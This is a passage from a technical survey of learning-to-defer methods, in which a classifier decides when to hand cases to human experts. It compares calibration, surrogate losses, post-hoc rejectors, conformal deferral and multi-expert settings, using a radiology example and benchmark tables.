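Calibration still has some value here. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) explains that forecasts are calibrated exactly when a decision-maker has no swap regret in any decision problem. Swap regret is what the decision-maker could gain by attaching a different action to each forecast. In the example, the only forecast is 80% and its action is to defer, and changing that to "keep" would lower accuracy to 75%. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines decision calibration, which is tailored to a chosen set of decision problems and also lets the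 decision-maker calculate expected losses correctly. The hospital would correctly expect 80% accuracy but would have no sign that 85% was possible.

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) split the loss from acting on imperfect probabilities into calibration regret, which recalibration removes, and grouping regret, which remains because cases with the same forecast have different true probabilities. They prove that recalibrating a score and applying the right threshold gives the best decisions possible from that score alone. Reducing the loss further requires more information about the case, such as the scan itself.

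Their analysis covers yes-or-no decisions with a fixed threshold, so it applies to the example if the decision is whether to defer and the threshold is the model's 75%. The grouping loss is the variance of the radiologist's true chances of being right among scans with the same estimate, here $0.15^2$, or 0.0225. Their lower bound uses this variance, the 80% average and the 75% threshold, and gives a grouping regret of at least 1.25 percentage points. The actual regret is five points. The bound is lower because the variance doesn't determine how many scans lie on the wrong side of the threshold or how far they are from it.

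One remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. If the two halves of the scans were among the subgroups, the estimates would have to be 95% and 65%, and the rejector would find the best rule. In tests on language tasks by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, multicalibration gave lower regret than ordinary calibration and was a less demanding alternative to retraining the model. But the hospital has to include the right subgroups, and it may not know where its radiologist is weak.

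Deferral also depends on comparing two estimates, and that comparison can be wrong even when each estimate is calibrated on its own. Suppose the model is also less accurate on the second half.

| | First half | Second half | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Radiologist right | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Estimate for the model | 90% | 60% | |
| Estimate for the radiologist | 80% | 80% | |
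| Decision | Keep | Defer | |
| System right | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

Both sets of estimates are calibrated, and the radiologist is better than the model on every scan. Yet the model still classifies half of the scans, so the system is less accurate than the radiologist alone. A hospital that relied on the estimates would expect the system to be 85% accurate.

A deferral rule therefore needs jointly calibrated estimates: among all scans with the same pair of estimates, the model and the radiologist should each be right as often as their estimates imply. In the second table, the scans with estimates of 90% and 80% fail this test because the radiologist is right on 95% of them. Joint calibration ensures that the rule makes the best use of the two estimates. The best possible system accuracy also requires estimates that separate the scans on which the radiologist is better from those on which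 the model is better.

### An estimate above 100%

With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, a perfectly trained network gives deferral the share $s_\perp = q/(1+q)$, so one can estimate the expert's chance as

$$\hat q = \frac{s_\perp}{1 - s_\perp}$$

Since no expert is right more than 100% of the time, a perfectly trained network never gives deferral more than half of the total. But the softmax formula that produces the shares doesn't enforce this limit. If a real network gives deferral a share of 0.6, the estimated probability that the expert is right is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5.

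Verma and Nalisnick give the example of an expert who is always right and a model that can only guess between two categories. The correct shares are 1/4 for each category and 1/2 for deferral. This deferral share is already at the limit, and any higher value gives an estimated probability above 1 that the expert is right. Near this point, the formula also magnifies errors about fourfold, so a deferral share that is 0.01 too low makes the estimate about 0.04 too low.

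The proof that the loss is consistent still holds. A share above one half is always the largest, so the system still defers, and deferring may well be correct. But the hospital can't use the estimate to tell a doctor how risky a deferred scan is, or to judge whether the likely gain is worth the radiologist's time.

Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 to check how often the estimated probability that the expert is right exceeds 1. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test photographs. When they capped these values at 1, the ECE of the estimates was 7.58%.

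The two figures are hard to reconcile. This expert's chance of being right is never above 75%, so an estimate of 1 is at least 25 points too high, and the 39.4% of estimates at 1 should alone add almost ten points to the ECE. The figures may come from different training runs, since the paper averages its results over six. Rounding estimates above 1 down to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because an estimate of 1 still means that the expert is certain to be right.

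The deferral share itself is a much worse estimate than the formula above. In a test with an expert who was always right on seven categories and guessed on three, its ECE was 37.15%, compared with 3.32% for the formula. Theory predicts this error, because the correct deferral share is only one half when the expert is certain to be right. Verma and Nalisnick also knew of no general way to correct the estimates after training, comparable to temperature scaling for an ordinary classifier.

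### One yes-or-no question for each option

Their alternative is a one-vs-all loss. The network still produces a raw score $z_k$ for each category and $z_\perp$ for deferral, but the scores no longer compete for a fixed total. Each answers its own yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a tumour?" or "Is the expert right?" The loss for one training example is

$$\phi(z_y) + \sum_{k \ne y} \phi(-z_k) + \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\phi(z_\perp) + \mathbf{1}[m \ne y]\,\phi(-z_\perp)$$

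where $\phi(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ is small when $z$ is large and positive. Suppose a scan shows a tumour and the radiologist missed it. Training then raises the score for "tumour" and lowers the scores for "healthy" and for deferral. The estimate of the expert's chance is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_\perp}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. A score of 2, for example, means 88%.

The loss is consistent because, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, choosing the largest score follows the optimal rule. Under these conditions, each score converts to the correct probability. The same increasing function converts every score, so the largest score belongs to the most probable category, or to deferral if the expert is more likely to be right than any category is to be true.

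In the CIFAR-10 test, the one-vs-all loss reduced the ECE from 7.58% to 3.01%, and system accuracy was slightly higher. Verma and Nalisnick also tested it on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories. The simulated expert was a second network with 74% accuracy that also used details such as the patient's age. They measured how far the histogram of the estimated risk that the expert would err had to shift to match the histogram of the true risk. The distance was 26.7 for the softmax loss and 8.0 for one-vs-all. Matching histograms do not guarantee accurate estimates for individual patients, though, because swapping two patients' estimates leaves the histogram unchanged.

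The main drawback is that the category probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. A network might give "healthy" a probability of 92% and "tumour" 14%. A hospital that acts on any tumour risk above 10% would act on the second number but not on the first, which implies a risk of only 8%. Verma and Nalisnick accept this in exchange for a usable estimate for the expert, arguing that accurate probabilities for every category are nearly impossible to achieve anyway. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or some categories are very rare, and both are common in medicine.

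### Symmetry or softmax

Cao and colleagues, who included Mozannar, agreed that the original estimates were faulty but proposed a different cause. In their view, the problem is that the loss is symmetric, meaning that swapping any two options only swaps their roles, while the quantities to estimate are not. The category probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's chance of being right can be anything from 0 to 1.

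They prove that every symmetric loss has this problem if it is consistent for ordinary classification and is extended to deferral by Mozannar and Sontag's method. If the true probabilities can be recovered from such a loss at all, it has an unbounded estimator of the expert's chance of being right. Any bounded estimator for the same loss is a modified version that agrees with the unbounded one at every output a perfectly trained network could produce.

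The argument relies on swapping deferral with an ordinary category. A loss for ordinary classification must be able to represent a category with probability 0.8. If the loss treats all options alike, it must also allow deferral a share of 0.8, although no real expert corresponds to that share. The formula for $\hat q$ then gives 4. Capping this at 1 still leaves the estimate too high, and choosing a lower cap would require already knowing the expert's accuracy.

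The theorem shows only that symmetric losses allow meaningless outputs, a narrower result than the word "impossibility" in its title might suggest. These losses still give exactly the right estimates after perfect training, and experiments are needed to measure how often real networks produce meaningless outputs.

Cao and colleagues' own loss keeps softmax but treats deferral differently. The category probabilities come from an ordinary softmax over the categories alone. The estimate for the expert is

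$$\hat q = \frac{e^{z_\perp}}{e^{z_\perp} + \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \max_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the loss for one training example is

$$-\log \hat p_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log \hat q - \mathbf{1}[m \ne y]\,\log(1 - \hat q)$$

where $\hat p_y$ is the estimated probability of the true category.

The subtraction in the denominator lets the system decide whether to defer by comparing either the raw scores or the probabilities. Suppose $e^{z}$ is 3 for "tumour", 1 for "healthy" and 9 for deferral. The probability of a tumour is 3/(3+1), or 75%, and the expert's estimated chance of being right is 9/(9+1), or 90%. Both denominators add the same 1, for the category that isn't on top, so the expert's estimated chance is higher than the top category's probability exactly when deferral has the higher raw score. The estimate can't exceed 1, and the category probabilities add up to 1.

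The experiments also included a symmetric version of one-vs-all, to separate the effect of symmetry from that of softmax. CIFAR-100 had a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 of the 100 categories and guessed on the others. In the other two data sets, real people classified the images, which were ordinary photographs in CIFAR10H and distorted ones in ImageNet-16H. ECE here measures the calibration of the estimated probability that the expert is right.

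| Data | Measure | Symmetric softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | System error | 18.69% | 18.44% | 19.64% | 19.30% |
| | Coverage | 40.34% | 58.18% | 70.44% | 84.72% |
| | ECE | 11.10% | 7.70% | 7.34% | 5.96% |
| CIFAR10H | System error | 3.82% | 4.30% | 4.00% | 3.65% |
| | Coverage | 41.28% | 37.08% | 92.75% | 94.20% |
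| | ECE | 6.64% | 2.46% | 0.95% | 0.94% |
| ImageNet-16H | System error | 15.08% | 15.15% | 14.17% | 12.59% |
| | Coverage | 26.41% | 23.08% | 21.56% | 39.48% |
| | ECE | 22.92% | 11.68% | 11.57% | 8.13% |

Comparing the two one-vs-all columns is the cleanest test of the claim about symmetry. Removing symmetry cut the ECE by more than half and raised coverage from 37% to 93% on CIFAR10H, but made almost no difference on ImageNet-16H. Symmetry therefore explains part of the problem, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it.

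Coverage varies far more than error does. On CIFAR10H, the symmetric softmax system sent about 59% of photographs to people and the asymmetric one sent about 6%, yet their error rates differed by only 0.17 percentage points. The bound on misallocation suggests that this is because choosing the wrong one of the two reduces accuracy only slightly when a person and the model are about equally likely to be right on most photographs. Unnecessary deferrals still take up people's time, so a hospital that compared only system accuracy would overlook the time saved, which is the main benefit of better estimates.

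Cao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for networks whose training is imperfect. If the average training loss exceeds its minimum by $\epsilon$, the system's error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The same limit applies to the classifier's error rate when it answers every case itself. The guarantee is loose. An excess loss of 0.01 allows up to 14 percentage points of additional error, and guaranteeing at most one point requires an excess of no more than 0.00005. A developer also can't measure the excess directly, because the minimum loss is unknown.

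### Several experts at once

A hospital with several radiologists needs to estimate when each one is right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* extended both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to multiple experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can make some losses perform worse, even when the experts are good.

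The original softmax loss adds a term for every expert who was right on an example, and all of these terms act on the same softmax probabilities. If eight experts were right, the update to the network is nine times as strong as it would be from the category term alone at the same scores. Adding an exact copy of a radiologist changes the probabilities and gives more weight to easy scans that everyone reads correctly, even though it doesn't change who should read a scan.

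The asymmetric softmax loss avoids this multiplication, but some interference remains. The category scores appear in the denominator of $\hat q$, so errors in the estimates for the experts also shift the category scores. These effects average to zero for a perfectly trained network, but on a single example they can add up across all the experts.

Montreuil and colleagues' solution is to separate the estimates completely. For $J$ experts, the loss is

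$$-\log \hat p_y \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \Bigl( t_j \log \hat q_j + (1 - t_j) \log (1 - \hat q_j) \Bigr)$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if expert $j$ was right and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the experts' part. The category probabilities come from a softmax and each $\hat q_j$ from its own score, as in one-vs-all. The two parts can still share the layers of the network that process the image.

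They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped.

| Method | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 90.8% |

The first three losses produced systems less accurate than a classifier with nobody to defer to. Accuracy fell much less with real people's answers. On CIFAR10H with 20 answers per photograph, system accuracy was 96.2% for separate estimates, 96.0% for one-vs-all and 95.3% for asymmetric softmax. The interference matters most with a large pool of similar experts, so it is less of a concern for a hospital with one radiologist.

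With a single expert, the new loss is an ordinary classification loss plus a loss for predicting whether the expert is right. Raghu and colleagues used a similar method in 2019, comparing two separately learned confidences, and the original surrogate was meant to improve on it. The remaining difference is that the new loss lets one network learn both confidences from shared layers.

### When the rejector is uncertain

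Even with a good loss, the rejector's decision is uncertain in some cases, but an ordinary rejector must still choose between keeping and deferring. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, allow it to return a set or an interval instead. A set containing both "keep" and "defer" means it is uncertain whether the model or the expert should answer. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, also use conformal prediction, but their sets contain the model's possible labels. They don't train a rejector, because a trained one may need substantial retraining when the experts change.

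The standard conformal method can turn uncertainty about an expert into a set of possible outcomes. Suppose a hospital has 999 past scans that were not used in training. For each scan, it takes the estimated probability of the actual outcome (the radiologist being right or wrong) and subtracts it from 1. If 900 of the results are at most 0.7, the set for a new scan includes every outcome with an estimated probability of at least 0.3. When the radiologist's estimated chance of being right is 95%, the set contains only "right". At 60%, it contains both outcomes, because "wrong" still has a probability of 40%.

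If the new scans resemble the old ones, the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This is an average over all scans, and the rate may be much lower on difficult ones. The method can't supply information that the estimates lack. With the constant estimate of 80% from the earlier example, a 90% guarantee puts both outcomes in the set for every scan. The hospital learns that the estimate is too vague, but not which half of the scans its radiologist reads well.

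Fang and Nalisnick report that acting on the rejector's uncertainty led to safer decisions in tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech detection. In an earlier workshop version, which built on the one-vs-all loss and used CIFAR-10, they name abstention and consensus prediction as two ways to act on this uncertainty.

When the system abstains, neither the model nor the expert answers, so a hospital would need somebody else to take the case. Abstaining can also be wasteful. If the model and the radiologist would each be right about a scan 97% of the time, the rejector may have low confidence in choosing between them even though the choice hardly matters.

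A hospital could apply consensus by having both the model and the radiologist read the uncertain scans and accepting the answer only when they agree. Suppose each is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. They would agree on 62.5% of the scans and be right on 90% of those. The radiologist would have to read every uncertain scan, and the remaining 37.5% would need a third opinion. If the model and the radiologist tend to misread the same scans, their agreement is less reliable. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every scan and still be right on only 75%.

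## Joint training or a deferral rule added afterwards, 2022 to 2026

A hospital that wants a deferral system can train the classifier and the rejector together on scans that its radiologists have also read, or it can fit a rejector to a finished classifier. Joint training allows a limited classifier to specialise in the cases that the expert reads badly, which can make the pair more accurate. The reasons for adding the rejector later are mostly practical. Large pretrained models are expensive to retrain, a hospital may be unable to retrain a product it has bought, and its radiologists change over time.

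### A perfect pair that is hard to find

Mozannar and colleagues studied a simple setting in which specialising matters, with a linear classifier and a linear rejector. Each compares a weighted sum of a patient's measurements with a cut-off. Without deferral, if some linear classifier makes no errors, linear programming finds one quickly. With deferral, even if some linear classifier and rejector together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problems, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

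The proof shows that learning to defer contains an older problem already known to be hard. For example, a disease might be present only when two unknown risk scores, each a weighted sum of measurements, are both above zero. The expert calls every patient healthy. A rejector and classifier can together make no errors if the rejector sends the expert everyone whose second score is below zero and the classifier applies the first score to the rest. Finding such a pair from data means recovering two scores that together explain the disease, which is the older problem. This expert is unrealistic, and the theorem covers only the worst case, so real data may be easier.

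An exact search is still possible on moderate amounts of data. For training case $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers it, $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and $e_i$ be 1 if the expert does. The number of system errors is the sum of $(1-r_i)\,t_i + r_i e_i$. The product of the two unknowns $r_i$ and $t_i$ is awkward for standard solvers, so Mozannar and colleagues replace it with a new variable $u_i$:

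$$\text{minimise } \sum_i (u_i + r_i e_i) \quad\text{with}\quad u_i \ge t_i - r_i, \quad u_i \ge 0$$

At the minimum, $u_i$ is 1 if the classifier keeps a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Further linear constraints tie $r_i$ and $t_i$ to the weighted sums. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can handle. With 1,000 patients, it has 2,000 yes-or-no variables. One more constraint can limit the number of deferrals or require equal error rates in two groups.

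In a test with 1,000 artificial training cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact search reached 11.2% and the best earlier method 21.4%. But the search becomes slow on large datasets, and it can overfit because it minimises errors on the training cases.

### A loss that leaves deferred cases alone

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss did badly in these tests, although it is consistent. Consistency is a guarantee about training over all possible functions, so it does not cover a developer who is restricted to linear ones. Realizable consistency instead applies to a chosen family of models. If some classifier and rejector in the family together make no errors, minimising the loss within that family will find such a pair.

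The original loss fails this test because it penalizes the network for not also identifying the true category of a case it correctly defers. When the expert is right, the loss is $-\log s_y - \log s_\perp$, where $s_y$ is the share for the true category and $s_\perp$ the share for deferral. A network that correctly defers, giving 0.98 to deferral and 0.01 to each of two categories, still has a loss of 4.63. To lower it, the network has to learn the true category of a case it will defer. For a linear classifier, that can worsen the fit on the cases it should keep.

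Mozannar and colleagues' RealizableSurrogate adds the two shares before taking the logarithm:

$$-2\log\bigl(s_y + \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,s_\perp\bigr)$$

The same network now has a loss of only 0.02. When the expert is right, the loss doesn't depend on how the network divides the total between the true category and deferral. The loss depends only on the true category when the expert is wrong.

The proof of realizable consistency has two steps. First, multiplying all the raw scores of a perfect pair by a large number leaves its decisions unchanged but moves the winning share towards 1 on every case, so the loss approaches zero. Second, a system that gets a case wrong has a loss of at least 0.81 on it, because the options that would have been right hold at most two-thirds of the total. An average loss of zero therefore means no errors.

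The new loss isn't convex, because a convex loss with this guarantee would contradict the hardness theorem. Training could in principle get stuck, but in the linear tests with a perfect pair, ordinary training still reached zero training error. For larger networks, Mozannar and colleagues give up the guarantee and mix in some ordinary classification loss so that the classifier also learns from deferred cases.

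They couldn't tell whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They start from the cost of a single case. If $c$ is the cost of deferring it, between 0 and 1, the system's cost equals

$$c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output} \ne y] + (1-c)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output is neither } y \text{ nor deferral}]$$

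Deferral makes the first indicator 1 and the second 0, which gives $c$. A wrong category makes both 1, which gives 1. Replacing the indicators with a decreasing function $\Psi$ of the shares gives a family of losses:

$$c\,\Psi(s_y) + (1-c)\,\Psi(s_y + s_\perp)$$

If $c$ is the expert's error and $\Psi(t) = -\log t$, this is half of RealizableSurrogate. As a check, with two categories, a model whose top probability is 0.85 and an expert who is right 90% of the time whichever category is true, the shares that minimize the loss are 0.386 and 0.019 for the categories and 0.594 for deferral. The system therefore correctly defers.

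Choosing $\Psi(t) = 1 - t$ extends both guarantees to any cost between 0 and 1, which can include a fee for the expert's time. The loss then equals the average cost of a system that picks its action at random, using the shares as probabilities. Its gradient almost vanishes when the network is confidently wrong, which is a drawback in training.

In Mao and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the better of two new loss functions beat the best earlier one by 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on hate speech, 0.16 on defendants' records and 0.05 on CIFAR10H. These differences were smaller than the variation between the three runs. Realizable consistency explains why some methods fail on artificial data, but it made no measurable difference to accuracy on these datasets.

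### How much joint training gains with real people

*Who Should Predict?* also contains the most direct comparison between joint and separate training. The separate method, from Raghu and colleagues, compares two confidences. The table also includes a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence. All figures are system accuracies. The last column uses the mixed version of the loss, and the ImageNet-16H row averages four levels of image distortion.

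| Data | Expert | Threshold only | Two confidences | Original joint loss | RealizableSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, perfect pair exists | Simulated | 88.2% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated, perfect on 5 of 10 categories | 74.7% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR10H | People | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-16H | People | 83.8% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
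| Hate speech | People | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Defendants' records | People | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | Doctors | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | Doctors | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

With simulated experts, RealizableSurrogate beat the two-confidence method by 6 and 17 percentage points. With human answers, it did better in six of nine comparisons (counting the four distortion levels separately), but its average lead was only 0.3 points. In four of the nine comparisons, the plain threshold was the best of the seven methods tested.

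One likely reason is that real people's strengths are harder to learn. A simulated expert who is perfect on five categories and guesses on the rest has a pattern that is easy to learn. If a person is about equally reliable on every image, there is no such pattern, and Chow's constant cost is correct. The human datasets are also small. ImageNet-16H has 1,200 images at each distortion level, with about 840 used for training and 240 for testing, so one test image changes accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

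### When asking the expert has a price

The experiments so far set no penalty for consulting the expert. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), added a fixed penalty $f$ for each deferral and found that training with the joint losses then produced poor classifiers.

The problem arises because Mozannar and Sontag's loss weights each option by the highest cost of any option minus that option's own cost. If the expert misreads a scan, deferring costs $1 + f$ and a wrong category costs 1, so every wrong category receives a weight of $f$. Training then rewards the network for assigning some probability to wrong categories, which is known as label smoothing. If one of $K$ categories is certain to be correct and the expert always gets the case wrong, the best probability is $(1+f)/(1+Kf)$ for the true category and $f/(1+Kf)$ for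 each of the others.

| Categories | Fee | Best share for the true category | Best share for each wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.009 |

The true category still has the largest share, so the loss remains consistent. But with 100 categories the gap is only nine percentage points, and a network trained on limited data can easily confuse the true category with another. Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all loss has a similar problem once it includes a fee.

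Narasimhan and colleagues propose two remedies. The first leaves the fee $f$ out of training and trains one network to estimate both the category probabilities and the expert's chance $\hat q$ of being right. The system then defers when $\hat q - f$ is at least the top category probability. If a radiologist's time becomes more expensive, the hospital only has to change $f$. The method is only partly suited to models that are already trained, because both estimates still come from one network.

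The second remedy freezes the classifier $h$ and trains only a rejector with raw score $r$, which defers when $r$ is positive. With $\phi(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ as before, its loss is

$$\mathbf{1}[h \ne y]\,\phi(r) + \bigl(\mathbf{1}[m \ne y] + f\bigr)\,\phi(-r)$$

The fee affects the decision to defer but can no longer make the classifier worse. On scans where the model errs 30% of the time and the radiologist 10%, a fee of 0.1 brings the expected loss from deferring to 0.2. The rejector's output should then be $0.3/(0.3 + 0.2)$, or 60%, which is above the 50% threshold for deferring.

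They tested both remedies with small networks that could defer to larger ones trained on only some of the categories. Both remedies beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, particularly low ones. When the penalty for deferring was high, the jointly trained systems did worse than the same small network trained normally without an expert. A plain confidence threshold did badly when it deferred many cases to these specialists, but it was competitive when the larger network performed well on all categories.

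These results count against two particular losses, not against joint training in general. The $1-t$ loss from Mao and colleagues (2024) doesn't reward wrong categories, and it allows a fee as long as deferring is never penalized more than a wrong answer, but their experiments didn't include a fee. Adding the rejector afterwards also has a drawback, since it can't repair a poor classifier.

### A rejector for a finished model

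Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, leave the classifier unchanged and learn which cases it handles better than the expert does. They give each past case one weight for the model and one for the expert. Each weight is $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that case and $\gamma$ is a setting called the temperature. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1 and 0.135. The reweighted data form what they call an ideal distribution, on which the model or expert does well but which stays close to the original data. A case should go to the expert if it is more common in the expert's ideal distribution than in the model's.

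A developer can estimate this ratio by training an ordinary two-way classifier. The training data includes every past scan twice, once labelled "model" with the model's weight and once labelled "expert" with the expert's weight. If the model and the radiologist both read the scan correctly, the two copies have equal weight. If only the radiologist did, the "expert" copy has about seven times the weight of the other. For scans that the model reads correctly 85% of the time and the radiologist 90%, the average weights are 0.870 and 0.914, so the trained score should be 48.8% "model". The hospital sorts new scans by this score and defers as many of the lowest-scoring ones as it chooses. It can change that number without retraining the classifier.

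The best decision, however, depends on the difference between the model's and the expert's chances of being right, and a ratio can rank cases differently. For example, if the model reads one scan correctly 90% of the time and the radiologist 99%, deferring it gains nine percentage points. Deferring a second scan, where the figures are 20% and 25%, gains only five. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the ratios are 0.92 and 0.88, so the system would defer the second scan first.

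If deferral has no fee, this problem doesn't affect the decision, because the ratio is below 1 exactly when the radiologist is better. With a fee, Soen and colleagues prove that the method is consistent for plain error counts if the model and the expert have different temperatures, chosen to suit the fee. Their main experiments use the same temperature for both. The general guarantee for that case has an extra error term, which vanishes when, for instance, the input fully determines the label.

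Tests of the density-ratio method used CIFAR-100 and medical images, with larger networks as the experts. On clean data, the methods performed similarly. When the training data had wrong labels or rare categories, or when the expert was a specialist, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. A simpler rejector, which predicts the difference between the model's and the expert's correctness, beat it in two settings but failed badly in a third. The tests included no jointly trained system, so developers can use the results to choose among rejectors for an already trained model, but not to decide whether to train jointly.

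### Deferral without training

Bary and colleagues defer without training a rejector. A conformal predictor turns the trained model's output into a set of plausible labels. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it defers to the expert whose past answers best distinguished between the labels in that set.

For a skin image, the set might be "melanoma" and "mole". One dermatologist is right on 90% of all past cases but only 75% of those involving these two labels. Another is right on 80% overall and 92% on these two, so the second gets the image. The calculation uses only past cases where both the true label and the doctor's answer are in the set. It therefore leaves out cases where a doctor mistook melanoma for a condition outside the set, which seems a weakness.

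On CIFAR10H, this method reached an accuracy of 99.57%, compared with 92.39% for the model alone. The strongest human baseline, which used the answer from whichever of each image's roughly 50 annotators was most accurate overall, reached 98.95%. However, the system deferred 63% of the images, and Bary and colleagues report the result for the error allowance that gave the highest accuracy. Their other dataset, ImageNet-16H, is weak evidence because people labelled distorted images while the model classified clean ones. With the strongest model, the system consulted people on only about four of 200 images.

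The main advantage is that a hospital can add a doctor without new training, using only a record of that doctor's past answers. According to Bary and colleagues, trained methods have needed between 700 and 179,200 labelled examples, often several thousand. Their own method had about 20 answers per category from each person on CIFAR10H, and with about 15 it fell below the best human baseline. For seven kinds of skin lesion, 20 per category would mean 140 readings per doctor, which could take a long time to collect if some of the lesions are rare.

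The method also assumes that a doctor is equally accurate on all cases with the same label, so it can't learn that a particular doctor makes more errors on images from an old scanner. A trained rejector could in principle detect this.

### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, joint training needs one deferral option for each. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the two kinds of consistency to this case. If deferring to expert $j$ costs $c_j$ and that option's share is $s_{\perp j}$, the loss in their family that has both guarantees simplifies to

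$$1 - s_y - \sum_j (1 - c_j)\,s_{\perp j}$$

As with one expert, this is the average cost of a system that chooses each action with probability equal to its share. The proof of realizable consistency covers the logarithmic version only when there is a single expert.

To calculate this loss, a developer needs every expert's answer to every training case. These answers are easy to get when the experts are other models, but three radiologists and 5,000 scans would require 15,000 readings. The loss also doesn't limit how many cases the trained system sends to each radiologist.

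Mao and colleagues also analyse a two-stage version, in which the already trained classifier counts as one of the experts and the system learns only how to choose among them. The guarantees hold under mild conditions for one classifier and one radiologist. With three or more decision-makers, the proofs assume that at most one is right on each case. Any easy scan that everyone reads correctly violates this assumption, so the guarantees would apply to few real hospitals.

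Their experiments used artificial experts. The joint version had two, each always right on 30% of the categories. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the new loss raised system accuracy to 96.1%, from 95.9% and 95.8% for two earlier losses. But it deferred 73% of the photographs, compared with 35% and 21% for the earlier losses. The test did not penalize consulting the experts, but in a hospital, an extra 0.2 percentage points would hardly justify doubling the radiologists' work.

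### Buying information for the expert

A radiologist may read a scan better with the patient's earlier scans or a blood test. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose both an expert and a source of information for that expert. The system has to choose before it sees the information, and each expert and source has a fee. For each expert, the best policy finds the source, or no source, that gives the lowest total of expected errors and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total.

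A natural way to train a system that chooses both an expert and an information source is to multiply the losses for the two choices. Even with perfect training, this can select the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's expected cost is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with an expensive source, while the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the source. With exponential losses, however, the product method scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It picks the second expert, which has the lower score, because the first expert's score includes the high cost of using the source, even though the best choice doesn't use it.

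Montreuil and colleagues' alternative uses one expert, given no extra information, as a reference. A network estimates how often the reference is wrong. For every other combination of expert and information, it estimates one error rate for cases the reference gets right and another for cases it gets wrong. If the reference fails on 20% of cases, and a combination fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. The reference's result is known for every training case, so even cases with no extra information improve the estimates.

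The gains were small. On a fact-checking task, with three language models as the experts and retrieved passages as the information, the average cost at one fee level was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a loss that treats every combination as a separate option. On a fraud task, it was 0.253 compared with 0.258. All of the experts were models, which can answer the same case with and without each source. Collecting such data from people would be much harder, because a radiologist who has seen a blood test can't then read the scan as if they hadn't.

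### When each approach does better

The studies can be roughly compared on CIFAR10H because they all used the same online workers' answers, although their networks and test images differed. The first three rows come from Mao and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

| Method | Training | Who answers deferred images | Deferred | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | Joint | Average person | 35.7% | 96.3% |
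| RealizableSurrogate | Joint | Average person | 33.4% | 96.6% |
| Mao and colleagues (2024) | Joint | Average person | 23.2% | 96.8% |
| Bary and colleagues | None for the rejector | Random person | 26.3% | 96.9% |
| Bary and colleagues | None for the rejector | Person chosen for each image | 62.7% | 99.6% |

When an average person answered, the untrained rule was about as accurate as the model trained with the best joint loss and deferred about as often. Choosing the right person for each image raised accuracy far more than any change of loss did, but it required many more deferrals and a large pool of people with known records.

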